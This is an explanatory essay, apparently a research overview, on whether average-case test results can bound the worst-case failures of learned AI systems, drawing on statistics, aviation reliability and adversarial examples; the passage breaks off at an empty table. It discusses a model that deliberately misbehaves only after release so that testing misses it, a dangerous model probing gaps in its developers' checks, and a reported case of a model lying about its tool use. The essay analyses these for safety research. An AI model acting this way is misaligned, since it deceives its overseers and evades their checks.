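# Can average-case test results bound the worst-case behaviour of learned AI systems?

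## What do "average case" and "worst case" mean for a learned system?

Image classifiers, game-playing programs and chat assistants are learned systems: their behaviour comes from fitting a model to data rather than from rules written by a programmer. Developers usually evaluate such a system by running it on a collection of test inputs and counting how often the result is good enough. This measures average performance on inputs of that kind, but the system can perform far worse on the input it handles worst. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) gives the example of game-playing programs such as AlphaZero, which outplay humans but remain highly vulnerable to adversarial attacks, meaning inputs chosen to make them fail.

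The gap between average-case and worst-case behaviour matters most where one failure would do great damage. Developers need evidence beyond testing to show that such a system is safe to use, unless a good average can limit how badly the system behaves in the worst case. Researchers use "worst case" to mean several different things, so deciding whether it can requires some care with terms.

### An average and a maximum

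Suppose an assistant accepts a million phrases, all equally likely. It answers 999,999 of them well and fails every time on the remaining one. A failure is an output that is unacceptable under a stated criterion. In this example, it could be giving out another user's password.

The million phrases form the input set, X. The test distribution, D, is the source of the evaluation inputs, and in this case it gives each phrase a probability D(x) of one in a million. The failure criterion becomes a function F, with F(x) = 1 if the assistant fails on phrase x and F(x) = 0 if it does not. The average-case failure rate is the probability of failure on an input drawn at random from D:

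A(D) = the sum of D(x) · F(x) over all x in X

Worst-case behaviour over a set S of inputs is the worst that the system does on any member of S, however unlikely that member is:

W(S) = the maximum of F(x) over all x in S

For the assistant, A(D) is one in a million and W(X) is 1. If S excludes the bad phrase, W(S) is 0. A(D) weights inputs by their probability and W(S) does not depend on probability, so a low A(D) shows only that the failing inputs have a small total probability.

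In *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*, Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018) define the same two notions for failures that come in degrees. They replace F with a loss, a number that is higher for worse outputs. The expected risk is the average loss over D, and the worst-case risk is the highest loss (strictly, the least upper bound) on any input with nonzero probability under D. They note that a model with low expected risk may still do arbitrarily badly on any given input. A random sample is enough to estimate the average, but a naive computation of the maximum has to check every possible input. That is feasible for a million phrases, but not for the 10^500 possible prompts of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) from a vocabulary of 100,000.

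Some standards fall between the average case and the worst case. *Probabilistically Robust Learning* (Robey, Chamon and colleagues, 2022) requires a classifier to be right on most small alterations of an input, but allows it to be wrong on up to a share ρ of them. Suppose the million phrases are all rewordings of one request. The assistant passes if ρ is one in 100,000 but fails if ρ is zero. Whether the laxer standard is good enough depends on who or what picks the rewording.

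### Two sources of chance

So far we have assumed that the assistant gives one fixed answer to each phrase. A language model usually samples each token from a probability distribution, so the same query can produce a harmless answer once and a harmful one the next time. Chance then affects both which query arrives and which output the model samples. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the probability that a fixed query produces a given behaviour the query's elicitation probability. We write p(x) for the elicitation probability of failure on query x. Replacing F(x) with p(x) in both formulas makes A(D) the average of p(x) and W(S) the highest p(x) in the set.

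Two assistants can have the same average failure rate but very different worst cases. Suppose the first always fails on one phrase and never on any other, while the second fails once in a million samples on every phrase. A(D) is one in a million for both, but W(X) is 1 for the first and one in a million for the second. A person who learned the bad phrase could make the first assistant fail at will, but no choice of phrase would make the second more likely to fail.

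*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) shows how much a test can miss when it samples only one answer per query. The researchers gave five small open models 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak (a prompt designed to get round a model's safety training). When each model gave one answer per request, choosing the most probable token at every step, Llama-3.1-8B produced a harmful output for 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, it produced at least one harmful output for 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%. These percentages are shares of requests with at least one harmful answer. For many requests, the chance that a given answer was harmful was tiny. Another model judged the answers, and with this many samples even rare judging errors matter. If the judge wrongly flagged one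 harmless answer in 10,000, that error alone would mark about 63% of requests. Olmo's 17.9% suggests that the judge was much more accurate than that, at least on Olmo's answers.

A model that samples from its full distribution gives every string of tokens some probability, however small, so it could produce nearly any output. The worst case for such a model therefore has to depend on how probable a failure is, rather than on whether one is possible.

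### Four questions under one name

The first kind of worst case is the worst of n ordinary uses, where "ordinary" means drawn from one fixed distribution, the same in testing and in deployment. With the original assistant, the chance of at least one failure in n independent uses is 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^n, which is about 0.1% for a thousand uses, 63% for a million and 99.995% for ten million. Angell and colleagues use the same figures to show that a million queries a day, each with a one-in-a-million chance of harm, give one harmful output a day on average. A footnote of theirs treats this expected count as the probability of at least one harmful output, which is actually about 63%. Jones and colleagues distinguish worst-query risk, the highest elicitation probability p(x) among the n queries, from aggregate risk, the probability of at least one failure when one output is sampled from each query.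 Aggregate risk is 1 − (1 − p(x₁)) · (1 − p(x₂)) · … · (1 − p(xₙ)), and it can be high even when every p(x) is low. Ordinary uses in this sense can be malicious, and Jones and colleagues' test queries include attempts to extract instructions for making dangerous chemicals.

The deployment distribution, the inputs that a system meets in use, often differs from the test distribution. Any such difference is a distribution shift. If a newspaper prints the bad phrase and one request in a hundred now contains it, the assistant's failure rate rises from one in a million to one in a hundred, although the assistant hasn't changed. The worst case under distribution shift is the highest average-case failure rate over all the distributions that one thinks could occur in deployment. It depends heavily on how wide a range of distributions one includes. If one includes every distribution over X, one of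 them puts all its weight on the bad phrase, and the highest average equals W(X).

A third question is what an adversary can find by deliberately searching for the phrase. An attacker with no information who tries phrases in turn will need about 500,000 attempts on average, while one who can read the weakness from the model's internals may need only one. The worst behaviour an adversary can find therefore depends on both the system and the adversary. In research on image classifiers, the attacker usually has to stay within a small distance of an ordinary image. Uesato and colleagues define adversarial risk as the average, over ordinary inputs, of the highest loss within that distance, so it combines an average with a maximum. Even this combination is too hard to compute exactly, so researchers measure the loss that a particular attack achieves. That measurement can underestimate the adversarial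 risk but not overestimate it, and Uesato and colleagues call the shortfall the model's "obscurity" to that attack.

Last, "worst case" can mean the worst over all possible inputs, W(X), regardless of who might send them. Somebody still has to decide what X contains. Goodfellow and Papernot (2017), in *The challenge of verification and testing of machine learning*, say that one must first define the "legal" inputs, those the model ought to handle correctly, and that this set is often much larger than a benchmark's test set. The same difficulty arose earlier in control engineering. Chen, Aravena and Zhou (2007), in *Risk Analysis in Robust Control*, argued that some control problems have a conventional worst-case solution only if the designer excludes some feasible cases by assumption, and that the risk in the excluded cases can exceed the risk that a probabilistic design openly accepts.

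*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* argues that it matters whether any failure exists when an opponent is searching for one, since the opponent will tend to find it, but that it matters how common failures are when a process selects without regard to failure. The essay gives an example in which both apply. Training does not search for dangerous models, so what matters is how common they are among the models it could produce. Once a dangerous model exists, however, it would itself look for gaps in its developers' checks, so closing only some of them would achieve little.

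### What kind of bound

A bound is a limit on how large or small a quantity can be, and some bounds are more certain than others. For the assistant with fixed answers, a developer could run all million phrases and obtain W(X) with certainty. Formal verification aims for the same certainty without running every input, by proving mathematically that a system meets a specification on every input in a set. The tools that Goodfellow and Papernot described in 2017 could prove that an image classifier gives the same class to every point in a small neighbourhood of one chosen image. These proofs did not cover images outside the chosen neighbourhoods, and no one can list in advance all the images that a classifier will meet.

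A weaker kind of bound holds with a stated confidence. If the developer tests a random sample of phrases, the sample may happen to misrepresent the rest, but statistics can bound the probability of this. Learning theorists call such a result "probably approximately correct", where "probably" allows for a misleading sample and "approximately" for a margin of error. The result applies to the average over inputs from the distribution that supplied the sample. According to Goodfellow and Papernot, engineers seldom use learning theory's guarantees even for that distribution, because the guarantees are so conservative.

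An estimate has no such limit on its error. Jones and colleagues' forecasts are estimates in this sense, because they are extrapolated from the highest elicitation probabilities in a small test to a much larger deployment. They may be good forecasts, but they could still turn out too low.

Whether a bound is upper or lower matters as much as how firm it is. A tester who finds n failing inputs knows that at least n exist, which is a lower bound. For security, as Goodfellow and Papernot point out, one wants an upper bound, and no list of discovered failures provides that.

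### Why the question arose in AI safety

Many systems need no worst-case bound. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Mistakes then become new training data, the system adapts when its inputs change, and only average behaviour over long periods matters. His formal target is that, over T decisions, the total loss compared with a well-behaved system should grow no faster than ρ · k · √T, where ρ is the largest loss one decision can cause and k is the delay before retraining catches up. The average loss per decision then shrinks towards zero as T grows. Christiano gives reasons to expect such a result for neural networks, but no proof. If ρ is as large as everything at stake, meeting the target gives no protection, because a single decision could lose everything without exceeding the limit. Ziegler,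 Nix and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, likewise say that good average-case performance is the aim when no single action is catastrophic, and that avoiding worst-case failures becomes important when one could be.

*Learning with catastrophes* (Christiano, 2016) defines a catastrophe as an event so bad that we are unwilling to let it happen even once. To identify failures, an oracle, such as a human reviewer, reads a record of what the system observed and did. The oracle should mark the record as catastrophic only if the system made a catastrophically bad decision and its observations were plausible ones that it should have been able to handle. Christiano also assumes that some way of acting avoids catastrophe whatever the environment does. A commenter on the essay objected that this is a strong assumption. If the oracle judged by outcomes alone and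 the environment could do anything, some environments would end in catastrophe no matter how the system acted. So either the set of environments must be restricted, or the oracle must judge the decision as well as its result.

Christiano argued in 2018 that an average-case guarantee on the training distribution is not enough, because a powerful system that fails catastrophically may quickly do irreversible damage. He said the system must never fail too badly, not even on new distributions or with small probability. He thought the difficulty of meeting this requirement was one of the most likely reasons alignment might prove impossible for systems built with roughly the machine-learning methods we already have. Later work took up this formulation of the problem, but researchers still disagree about whether safety requires such a strong guarantee.

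Christiano distinguished benign failures from malign ones. A benign failure is one of incompetence, in which the system meets a situation it does not know how to handle and acts erratically or in a way that an outside attacker can exploit. In a malign failure, the system still acts competently, but in pursuit of an unintended goal. Benign failures can do serious harm where the stakes are high, but Christiano thought it neither necessary nor possible to eliminate them in the worst case. He thought malign failures were less likely, and that some combination of adversarial training, verification and looking inside the model might prevent them even in the worst case. He granted that the boundary between the two can blur. If a system predicts a person's preferences slightly wrongly, and then searches all strategies for the one that best satisfies the prediction, a small error of competence becomes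 a systematic push against what the person wants.

The corresponding failure criterion is acceptability, a minimum standard that a model is meant to meet on every input and that is weaker than good performance. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* (Hubinger, 2019) takes two conditions for this standard from Christiano. The first is that we can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and does well on average. The second is that requiring the model to always behave acceptably should not make a hard problem much harder. Honest mistakes are acceptable, and so is doing nothing of interest. If the assistant answers its one bad phrase with gibberish, it performs poorly on that input, but W(X) is still 0 by this standard. If it instead answers with a skilful attempt to get the user's passwords, W(X) is 1, even though the input and its probability are the same.

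A developer might add a penalty for unacceptable behaviour to the loss that training minimises. Hubinger expects any safe system to include something like this, but it gives only an average-case guarantee, which no longer holds once the deployment distribution differs from the training distribution.

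## How much does a clean test record show about failures under the same conditions?

Testing works best when conditions don't change between test and use. Suppose that test and deployment inputs come independently from the same distribution, and that a checker recognises every failure under the developer's chosen criterion. Even if the developer runs many tests and finds no failures, the true failure rate could still be high enough to matter once many people use the system.

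### The rule of three

Let p be the average-case failure rate and M the number of tests. Each test passes with probability 1 − p, so all M pass with probability (1 − p)^M. A system with a high p would rarely produce a clean record, which makes the record evidence against high values of p. By convention, statisticians reject any p that would give a clean record less than 5% of the time. The largest value they keep satisfies

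(1 − p)^M = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives M · ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/M

By the rule of three, no failures in M independent trials gives a 95% upper bound of about 3/M on the failure rate. A million clean tests give a bound of about three in a million, which would mean 3,000 failures a day if people use the system a billion times a day. The true rate may be far lower, or zero, but a system with that failure rate would pass a million-trial test about one time in twenty. The assistant with one bad phrase in a million would pass 37% of the time, and would then fail about 1,000 times a day.

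Raising the confidence level increases the bound only to 4.6/M at 99% and 6.9/M at 99.9%, but a bound ten times lower takes ten times as many tests. If a developer wants the chance of even one failure in N uses to stay under 1%, p has to be below about 0.01/N. By the rule of three, showing this takes 300 clean tests per use, or 300 billion tests for one day at a billion uses.

The 95% confidence level means that, for a system with any given failure rate, the method gives a correct bound at least 95% of the time. It is not the probability that a system with a clean record has a failure rate below the bound. Suppose a company tests 1,000 candidate models on a million inputs each, and every model has a failure rate of four in a million. About 18 will pass without a failure. If the company releases only those 18, every released model will have a failure rate above the bound despite its clean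 record.

An imperfect checker also weakens the result. If it catches only half of all failures, a clean record bounds the rate of catchable failures at 3/M, so the bound on the total failure rate is 6/M.

### The chance of a failure in the next N uses

A developer about to release a system may prefer a direct answer: given M clean tests, how likely is a failure in the next N uses? That requires a prior, meaning a view of how likely each failure rate was before any testing. Hubinger did this calculation in 2019 with a uniform prior, which treats every failure rate between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Averaged over that prior, the chance of M clean steps in a row is 1/(M + 1), and the chance of M + N clean steps is 1/(M + N + 1). Dividing the second by the first gives the chance that the next N steps are clean when the first M were. The chance of at least one failure is what remains:

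N/(M + N + 1)

After a clean test record, the chance of at least one failure is about 50% if there are as many uses as tests, and about 1% if there are 100 tests for each use. After a million clean tests, the chance of at least one failure in the next billion uses is 99.9%. Hubinger, who used M for the number of training steps and asked whether behaviour was acceptable, concluded that the risk is low only if M is much larger than N, which he thought hard to achieve. If a test costs about as much as a use, running 100 tests for every use makes testing 100 times as expensive as the service.

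The uniform prior is arguably too pessimistic, since it gives an untested system an even chance of failing on its first step. Hubinger called it conservative and hoped that real knowledge about a system would justify a better one. But the same test record can support very different conclusions, depending on what a developer assumes about rare failures beforehand. Suppose the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the system has no flaw at all, and spreads the other 50% evenly over all failure rates. After a million clean tests, the chance of a failure in the next billion uses is then only about one in a million. If the developer instead spreads the second 50% evenly over orders of magnitude, from certain failure down to one in a billion, that chance is 23%. The answers differ because the first prior gives almost no weight to failure rates between one in a billion and one in a million,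 which a million tests would probably miss and a billion uses would probably expose.

The requirement also loosens if the developer can survive a few failures, but not where a single failure is catastrophic. Let ε be the chance of at least one failure during deployment. Hubinger estimated numerically that the chance of d or more failures is roughly ε^d, and the chance of d failures in a row is roughly ε^d divided by N^(d−1). He called these estimates highly approximate, but the uniform prior gives nearly the same result for d or more failures at any time. If ε is 1% and it takes three failures to do serious harm, the risk of serious harm is about one in a million. The gain is much smaller when ε is close to 1. After a million clean tests, the chance of 1,000 or more failures in the next billion uses is still 37%, and the chance of 3,000 or more is 5%, which agrees with the rule of three.

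Testing also gives some protection against a model that misbehaves on purpose, but only if the model cannot tell tests from real use. Such a model can only misbehave at random, and it succeeds if its first failure comes after release. Hubinger worked out the failure rate that gives it the best chance of success. At that rate, the chance of at least one failure in N uses is N/(M + N), where M is the number of tests. This is almost the same as under the uniform prior. With 100 tests per use, the model would pass every test about 37% of the time, so its overall chance of passing and then misbehaving is about 0.4%.

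### Aircraft software and self-driving cars

Engineers met the same problem decades ago in software for aircraft, trains and power stations. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, cite a requirement that civil airliners have fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. They point out that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. Using a prior meant to represent complete ignorance, they find that a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing has a 50% chance of running for another t₀ hours. An observer with no other evidence would therefore need to see a billion hours without failure, about 114,000 years, to give the program a 50% chance of running for another billion.

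Littlewood and Strigini preferred the Bayesian calculation, but noted that classical statistics usually gives a result within a factor of ten of it unless the observer starts with very strong beliefs. In one of their examples, a tester wants to show that the median time to failure is a million hours but can test for only a thousand. The tester essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting. They looked for evidence that could justify such a belief, including the record of earlier products made by the same method. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer knew nothing about its success rate beforehand, the chance that it succeeds again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes leave an 8% chance of failure on the eleventh product. Combining a good development record with a long clean test helps, but in their judgement not dramatically.

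They did not deny that very reliable software exists. Before a large outage in January 1990, American telephone switches reportedly met a requirement of at most three minutes of downtime a year. But they doubted that anyone could have justified confidence in that performance before seeing the switches in operation.

Butler and Finelli, at NASA, reached a similar conclusion in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* by calculating how long a tester would wait to see a failure. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight, the average wait is about 1.14 million years when testing one copy and 114 years when testing 10,000. One failure is also too few for a reliable decision. In one example, distinguishing this system from one that is ten times worse, with small error rates in both directions, requires three failures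 and takes about 342 years with 10,000 copies.

Testing takes less time for a system that receives inputs slowly but runs quickly. Butler and Finelli calculated that if a system receives one input a day in service, and a test takes a tenth of a second, the same flight requirement would need about 1.3 years of testing. Developers of chat assistants have some of this advantage, since they can run many copies at once without waiting for users to type. But a popular assistant also has many users at once, and M has to grow with the number of uses.

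Butler and Finelli also show how a clean record can lead engineers to a much stronger conclusion than it supports. A common safety measure is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. Suppose each program fails once in 100,000 hours, and two programs fail together once in ten million hours because the same inputs are difficult for both. If their failures were independent, they would fail together only about once in ten billion hours. A century of testing would most likely show no joint failure, and engineers might take this as confirmation that the failures are independent. They would then believe the system is hundreds of times more reliable than it is. In an experiment by Knight and Leveson, 27 versions of a program ran on a million inputs and had far more joint failures than independence predicts. The experiment could detect this only because the programs failed fairly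 often, on average about seven times in 10,000 inputs.

The first round of tests usually finds failures, and developers repair the faults that caused them. Littlewood and Strigini give data from a command and control system. After 40 failures, total testing time was 6,380 units and the estimated average time to the next failure was 289 units. After 130 failures, the figures were 74,364 and 1,054. Testing time had grown nearly twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure had grown less than fourfold. Common faults show up first, so each later repair tends to remove a rarer fault and improve reliability less. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

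A repair also interrupts the clean record, because it may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini saw no way to gain confidence in the repaired program except to run it for a long time. Similarly, retraining a neural network to correct one behaviour can change others, so anyone who applies the old test record to the new model must assume that those other behaviours stayed the same.

Kalra and Paddock did the corresponding calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. American drivers had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that it does no worse. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take twelve and a half years to cover that distance. This standard is much looser than the one for aircraft. A fleet already in service can accumulate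 the miles, but this makes the public part of the test.

These precedents concern how much evidence black-box testing can supply. They apply to learned systems with little change, because the arithmetic is the same whether a programmer wrote the rules or a training process fitted them.

### Forecasting failures from past conversations

When failures are common, a developer can see enough of them to estimate a rate. The strongest recent evidence that such estimates hold in deployment comes from OpenAI. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took users' conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying information, cut each one off after a user's message and had a new model write the next reply. Language models acting as graders checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, including sexual content, help with violent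 crime, invented facts and lies about the use of tools. A failure here is a reply that a grader assigns to one of these categories. The share of failing replies in each category was the forecast for the new model. After release, the researchers checked the forecast by running the same graders on real traffic.

This design comes close to the favourable case, because the test inputs are a random sample of recent real use. The models also classified simulated conversations as tests about as rarely as real ones. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four models in the GPT-5 series, between August 2025 and March 2026. It excluded business customers, API use and conversations with attached files.

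The researchers registered forecasts for GPT-5.4, the newest of the four models, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts after release, before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. The forecasts for the earlier models were retrospective.

The simulation was good at predicting whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Williams and colleagues compared it with OpenAI's existing "challenging prompts" test, which uses real prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. Of the 13 cases where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation predicted the direction correctly in 12 (92%) and the challenging prompts in 7 (54%). Only four of the 13 were GPT-5.4 forecasts made without knowledge of the outcome. The simulation got all four right, and the challenging prompts got two.

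Three of the challenging prompts' six misses were on extremist content, where the prompts produced a failure rate of 0.0% for every model and so could not indicate any change. In real use, Williams and colleagues found that the rate went from 0.1 to 2.0, then 0.8, then 4.6 per 100,000 replies. These prompts were chosen because they had caused trouble before, but they still missed a problem that appeared in ordinary traffic, even though extremist content was rare there.

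The forecasts of actual rates were also fairly close. According to OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), the median forecast was off by a factor of 1.5. The researchers also compared the simulation with a simpler method, which assumed that each misbehaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score over all categories was slightly worse. The preregistered test did not support the claim that the simulation was more accurate (p = 0.66). The researchers attribute this partly to GPT-5.4 misbehaving about as often as its predecessor in many categories. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and in 3 of the other 9. This is encouraging, but a developer does not know before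 release which rates will change.

The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser tool to do arithmetic while behaving as though it had run a search. The simulation forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. The previous model's rate had been 11.0, so the simulation forecast a fall when the rate actually rose. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the gap. If the forecast came from about 200,000 replies, it rested on roughly three cases, for which the 95% upper bound would be about 4 per 100,000. Williams and colleagues blame differences between the simulated environment and the real one. They suspect the main cause was generating the simulated replies through a different sampling pipeline from the one that serves real users, which they say they have since fixed. They estimate that with a perfect copy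 of the environment, their largest error for GPT-5.4 would have been a factor of about 2.5. A statistical bound accounts for sampling error but not for differences between environments, which mattered far more here.

Even the distribution of real traffic changed over time. In a typical category, the misbehaviour rate varied more from week to week under a single model than it changed from one model to the next, although the researchers caution that OpenAI also adjusted the models' instructions during those weeks. The validation also used the same graders for the simulated and the real replies, so any misbehaviour they cannot recognise would be missing from both counts, and the forecast would still look accurate.

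The study also ran an automated audit of about 700,000 GPT-5.4 conversations to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed in advance, and found none. To turn this into a bound, Williams and colleagues assumed that the audit would detect any new kind that occurred at least ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds. Under these assumptions, no new kind was more common than about 1 in 35,000, with 95% confidence. The rule of three would give about 1 in 230,000 for a single known failure that the checker never misses, so not knowing what to look for made the bound almost seven times weaker. A new misbehaviour just below the 1 in 35,000 limit would occur more than 28,000 times in a billion replies.

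OpenAI states that the method, as used in these experiments, cannot be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages, and describes it as a complement to red-teaming, the deliberate search for failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations, and say that a simulation of one million would probably not include it. The chance of seeing it at least once is about 10%. A 95% chance would require about 30 million conversations, assuming that the old conversations include whatever triggers the failure. The researchers suggest that future versions could sample more heavily where failures are likely and correct for this afterwards, but add that this would not be enough if the failure came from a new ability not used in the old conversations.

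## Why does a good average say so little once the inputs change?

A larger sample gives a more precise estimate of how a system performs on the kinds of input the tests contain. It adds little information about inputs that are rare or absent in the test distribution, and these may become common after release. To conclude anything about them, a developer has to assume that the system's behaviour on them is related to its behaviour on the tested inputs.

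### Two systems with the same test results

Suppose a system f passes every test in a finite set T. A second system g could give the same output as f on every input in T and an unacceptable output on every other input. Both systems would have the same perfect record, so the record alone cannot show which one the developer has. Adding tests doesn't remove the problem as long as some inputs remain untested, because another g could match f on the larger set and fail on the remaining inputs.

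Random sampling helps with part of this. The definition of g depends on T, so the tests must be chosen first. If the developer then drew fresh tests at random, g would fail as soon as one of them fell outside T. Passing a random sample is therefore good evidence that a system does not fail on a large share of likely inputs. But by the rule of three, a million clean tests cannot rule out a system whose failing inputs have a total probability of one in a billion under D. Such a system may still fail on most of the inputs in X, because a test distribution of ordinary conversations gives almost no probability to most possible strings of text.

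Goodfellow and Papernot cite a related result, the "no free lunch" theorem, under which every classification algorithm is equally accurate on new test points when averaged over all possible datasets. But the datasets people meet in practice are a small and regular part of the possible ones, and training does not produce arbitrary functions. The existence of g proves that a developer needs some assumption about the system or its inputs, but not that systems which pass their tests usually fail elsewhere.

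### How far a failure rate can rise

One possible assumption limits how much the inputs change. Let Q be the deployment distribution, and keep the same failure criterion F. The new failure rate is

A(Q) = the sum of Q(x) · F(x) over all x in X

Multiplying and dividing each term by D(x) gives

A(Q) = the sum of [Q(x)/D(x)] · D(x) · F(x) over all x in X

Let r be the largest ratio Q(x)/D(x) for any input. Putting r in place of every ratio can only increase the sum, which then becomes r times the old failure rate:

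A(Q) ≤ r · A(D)

In the newspaper example, a phrase went from one in a million requests to one in a hundred. Then r is 10,000 and the bound is 1%, which equals the assistant's new failure rate. No better bound is possible from r and A(D) alone, because the inputs that became more common may be the ones that fail.

After M tests without a failure, a developer knows that A(D) is probably below 3/M, so the bound on the new failure rate becomes 3r/M. If no input becomes more than ten times as common, a million tests without a failure show with 95% confidence that the new failure rate is at most three in 100,000. The number of tests needed for a given bound grows in proportion to r.

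The bound is useless against an adversary who sends the bad phrase every time. In that case r is a million and r · A(D) equals 1, so the bound only says that the failure rate is at most 1, which is always true. The same happens with any failing input x. If an adversary always sends x, r is at least 1/D(x) and A(D) is at least D(x), so their product is at least 1. If D gives x zero probability, r is infinite.

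Even without such an adversary, r can be very large when inputs are long. If each of the 20 words in a request becomes twice as likely given the words before it, the whole request becomes 2^20 (about a million) times as likely.

Classical learning theory also has bounds that add to the failure rate instead of multiplying it. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) gives the usual form, in which accuracy changes by no more than the distance between the test and deployment distributions. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to the same set of inputs. The bound holds even when some inputs are entirely new. If 1% of deployment requests are of a kind that the tests never contained, and the rest are as before, the total variation distance is 1% and the failure rate can rise by at most one percentage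 point. But for a system that used to fail once in a million requests, that could be a 10,000-fold increase.

The ratio bound is tighter when familiar inputs only change in frequency. If half of the million phrases become twice as common and the other half disappear, the ratio bound limits the failure rate to two in a million, while the total variation bound limits it to about 50%. Neither bound is useful if an attacker can choose one rare input and repeat it.

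### When a low average rules out every failure

If a system always gives the same output to the same input, a low enough average determines the worst case. If the system fails on x, then A(D) is at least D(x). So if A(D) is smaller than the probability of the least likely input in X, the system cannot fail on any input in X, and W(X) is 0. This guarantee requires no knowledge of the network.

Ruling out every failure with random tests also takes many runs. With a million equally likely phrases, the developer would have to show that the failure rate is below one in a million. By the rule of three, showing this with 95% confidence takes more than three million random tests without a failure, while running each phrase once takes a million tests and gives certainty. The least likely input has a probability of at most one divided by the number of inputs, so random testing always needs at least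 three times as many runs as checking every input. The approach may be useful for a controller that reads a few switches, but is of no practical use for an assistant with 10^500 possible prompts.

If the system samples its outputs, the same reasoning limits the elicitation probability of failure on each input:

p(x) ≤ A(D)/D(x)

If a million phrases are equally likely and the average failure rate is one in a billion, no phrase can have a failure rate above one in a thousand. If the worst phrase fails that often, an attacker who repeats it a few thousand times can expect to succeed.

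### When a failure rate implies a nearby failure

For some distributions, even a small failure rate proves that most inputs lie close to one that fails. Ford, Gilmer and colleagues used this to explain adversarial examples, which are images that an attacker has altered very slightly to make a classifier give the wrong answer (*Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, 2019).

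An image can be treated as a list of n numbers, one for each colour value of each pixel. We make a noisy copy by adding independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every number. We assume the noise doesn't change which class is right, so the classifier fails if it gives the copy any other class. Let μ be the probability that it fails on a noisy copy of the image.

Suppose first that a flat boundary separates the errors from the correct answers. Only the noise at right angles to the boundary can push the image across it, and that part of the noise is a single Gaussian number with standard deviation σ, however large n is. The clean image is therefore zσ from the boundary, where z is the value that a standard Gaussian variable exceeds with probability μ, the error rate. If μ is 1%, z is 2.33, so with the σ of 0.1 in Ford and colleagues' example, the nearest error is about 0.23 away.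 The noise moves the image in all n directions at once, and its typical length is σ√n, which is 5.54 for small colour images with 3,072 numbers. So if random changes of length 5.54 cause errors 1% of the time, a change less than one-twentieth as long can also cause an error.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality extends the argument to real classifiers, which have curved boundaries. Among all error sets with probability μ, the one with a flat boundary keeps the noisy copies farthest from an error, so for any classifier at least half of the noisy copies lie within zσ of an error. If μ is one in a million, z is about 4.75. The typical noise in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels is about 388σ long, so at least half of the noisy copies are within about 1.2% of that length from an error. At least 99% are within 7.1σ.

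As errors become rarer, they move away only slowly. If μ falls from one in a million to one in a trillion, z rises from 4.75 to 7.03, so a million-fold improvement in the average increases the guaranteed distance by less than half.

The inequality measures distance from the noisy copies, so it doesn't directly apply to the clean image. But when Ford and colleagues searched for errors near clean images, they usually found them at about the distance expected if the boundary were flat. Noisy copies of one panda photograph were typically at a distance of 31.4 from the original, and a classifier labelled one in a thousand of them as a miniature poodle. A flat boundary would put the nearest such error at a distance of 0.246 from the original, and the search found one at 0.189.

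Other distributions have the same property. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018), by Gilmer, Metz and colleagues, proves a similar theorem for points on a high-dimensional sphere, where the most robust possible error set is a cap cut off by a plane. *Adversarial Risk and Robustness* (2018) covers strings of n random bits. If a fraction μ of all strings are errors, then half of all strings are at most √(n · ln(1/μ)/2) bit changes away from an error. For 10,000 bits and an error rate of one in a million, that is about 263 bits, or 2.6% of the string.

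These theorems apply only to distributions simple enough to describe exactly, unlike those of photographs or conversations. They also don't show how hard the nearby error is to find. They imply nothing if the error rate in noise is exactly zero, but zero is hard to reach. Ford and colleagues trained a classifier on noisy images until it was 99.9% accurate on its training data, but it was only 77.5% accurate on new images with the same noise. Randomised smoothing, a method of building robust classifiers, uses similar geometry to prove that no error lies nearby.

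### Models with equal scores

The system g was artificial, but *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) found that ordinary training also produces systems that match on the tests and differ elsewhere. The paper calls a training process underspecified if it can return many models that perform equally well on data like the training data. Such a process has no basis for selecting the models that will also work elsewhere.

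One example is a simple model of an epidemic. The early case numbers depend almost entirely on the growth rate, which is the transmission rate minus the inverse of the length of infection. Many combinations of transmission rate and length of infection give the same growth rate and fit the early data equally well, but they lead to predicted peaks that differ by orders of magnitude.

The researchers trained 50 copies of ResNet-50, a standard neural network for classifying images, on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The copies differed only in the random seed, which sets arbitrary details such as the network's starting values. The researchers tested all 50 on ordinary photographs, photographs with severe artificial damage, and ObjectNet, a collection that shows familiar objects in unusual settings.

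| Test | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across the 50 models |
|---|---|---|
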